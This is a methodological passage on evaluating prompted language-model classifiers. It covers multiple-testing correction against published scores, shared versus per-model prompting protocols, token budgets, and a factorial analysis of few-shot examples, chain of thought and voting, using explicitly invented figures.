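Papers often publish scores without the decisions behind them. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) compares a zero-shot classifier called Jev with scores from 24 papers, none of which gave intervals. The study redrew Jev's test items 10,000 times to test whether its score differed from the published one on each of 46 test sets. With 46 tests, a few would look significant by chance, so the study used the Holm correction. At the usual 5% level, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/46, the next below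 0.05/45, and so on until one fails.

The study also called two methods equal only if an equivalence test with a margin of 1 point was significant. It called the remaining cases inconclusive rather than treating a lack of significance as a tie. The procedure is second best because it can't pair the decisions and treats the published score as exact, but it is much better than comparing two bare numbers.

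### One protocol for all, or each model at its best

Giving every model the same protocol is defensible because no model gains an advantage from a better prompt, and others can easily repeat the test. It also suits an organisation that will send one prompt to whichever model is available. Guo and colleagues did the same with reasoning methods, giving them all one instruction and output format and reporting the tokens each used. As with any fixed prompt, a different template could have produced different gains.

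The choice of shared protocol can change how models rank. In the news-topic results from Dwivedi and Soni, Llama 3.3 70B ranked first of five models without examples and last with two. Akter and colleagues consulted the Gemini team and sensibly adopted its recommended prompts only where those prompts worked better for every model. An evaluator can also report results under two or three shared protocols and say whether the ranking holds under all of them.

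The other defensible aim is to compare the models at their best. A company that will tune its prompts for months doesn't care how a model performs with a prompt it would never use. If Mixtral scores 9 points lower when it writes out its reasoning, the company won't prompt it to do so. For this purpose the protocols may differ, but each model should get the same budget for finding and running its protocol.

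The budget includes the number of protocols the evaluator tries on each model and the labelled items available for choosing among them. Those labels could also be used to fine-tune a model. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuned models needed about 100 labelled examples on average to match prompted language models, though on two-label tasks they could need thousands to beat zero-shot prompting. Perez and colleagues' advice to compare tuned prompts with trained classifiers therefore matters even with a few hundred labels.

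The other part is the number of tokens used for each decision. If a chain of thought averages 200 tokens, 32 chains use 6,400, while a direct multiple-choice answer uses one. A reasoning model can use thousands of tokens in a single call, so counting calls isn't enough. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* notes that such models use many tokens even on easy inputs, so the reasoning setting changes the number of tokens per decision.

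The names of these settings are a poor guide to how much computation a model used. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, a product page from 2026, compares that model with Gemini 3 Pro at "High", Claude Opus 4.6 at "Max" and GPT-5.2 at "xhigh". On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, Deep Think scored 84.6% and Opus 68.8%. These may well be fair comparisons of each product at its strongest, but readers can't tell whether the models used similar amounts of computation. A plot of accuracy against tokens or price per item would be more informative than one score for each model.

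### Four kinds of prompt, eight scores

An evaluator can measure the separate effects of examples, written reasoning and voting by testing every combination of them, which is called a factorial design. If each is either used or not, there are eight protocols but only four kinds of prompt, because the same runs give both the single-run and the voted accuracy.

All the prompts use the same definition of a threat, the same final "Label:" line, and the same parser, temperature and output limit. Each few-shot prompt contains 16 labelled messages, and the chain-of-thought version adds a written reason to each one. The moderator draws five sets of examples. Using each set with and without reasons gives ten prompts, and two more prompts have no examples. Running all 12 prompts five times on 300 messages produces 18,000 replies.

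The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Direct, one run | Direct, vote | Chain, one run | Chain, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 78% | 79% | 84% | 87% |
| 16 examples | 83% | 84% | 85% | 88% |

An evaluator who had tested only the first and last protocols would have seen a gain of 10 points, but could not have divided it among the examples, the chain of thought and the vote. Even with all eight scores, there is no single correct division, because the gains depend on the order in which the components are added. Starting from 78%, adding the chain first raises the score by 6 points, the examples then add 1 and the vote 3. If the examples come first, they add 5 points, the chain then adds 2 and the vote again adds 3.

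The reason is that the examples and the chain overlap. The size of the overlap is the gain from the chain with examples minus its gain without them:

$$(85 - 83) - (84 - 78) = -4 \text{ points}$$

This quantity is called an interaction. A negative interaction could mean that both changes fix the same problem, such as a bias towards the label "threat". Error counts for each label would help to check this.

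Interactions are harder to measure than simple gains because they combine the noise of four scores. The moderator can compute the same expression for each message and find its standard deviation across messages. If that is 0.5, the standard error over 300 messages is $0.5/\sqrt{300}$, or 2.9 points, so an overlap of 4 points could be chance. Halving that error would take 1,200 messages.

A model that always reasons has no scores for the direct columns, so those cells should be left empty or labeled "lowest effort". For the other models, the moderator can now weigh accuracy against the number of output tokens. Without examples, a vote over five chains raises accuracy from 84% to 87% but uses five times as many output tokens.
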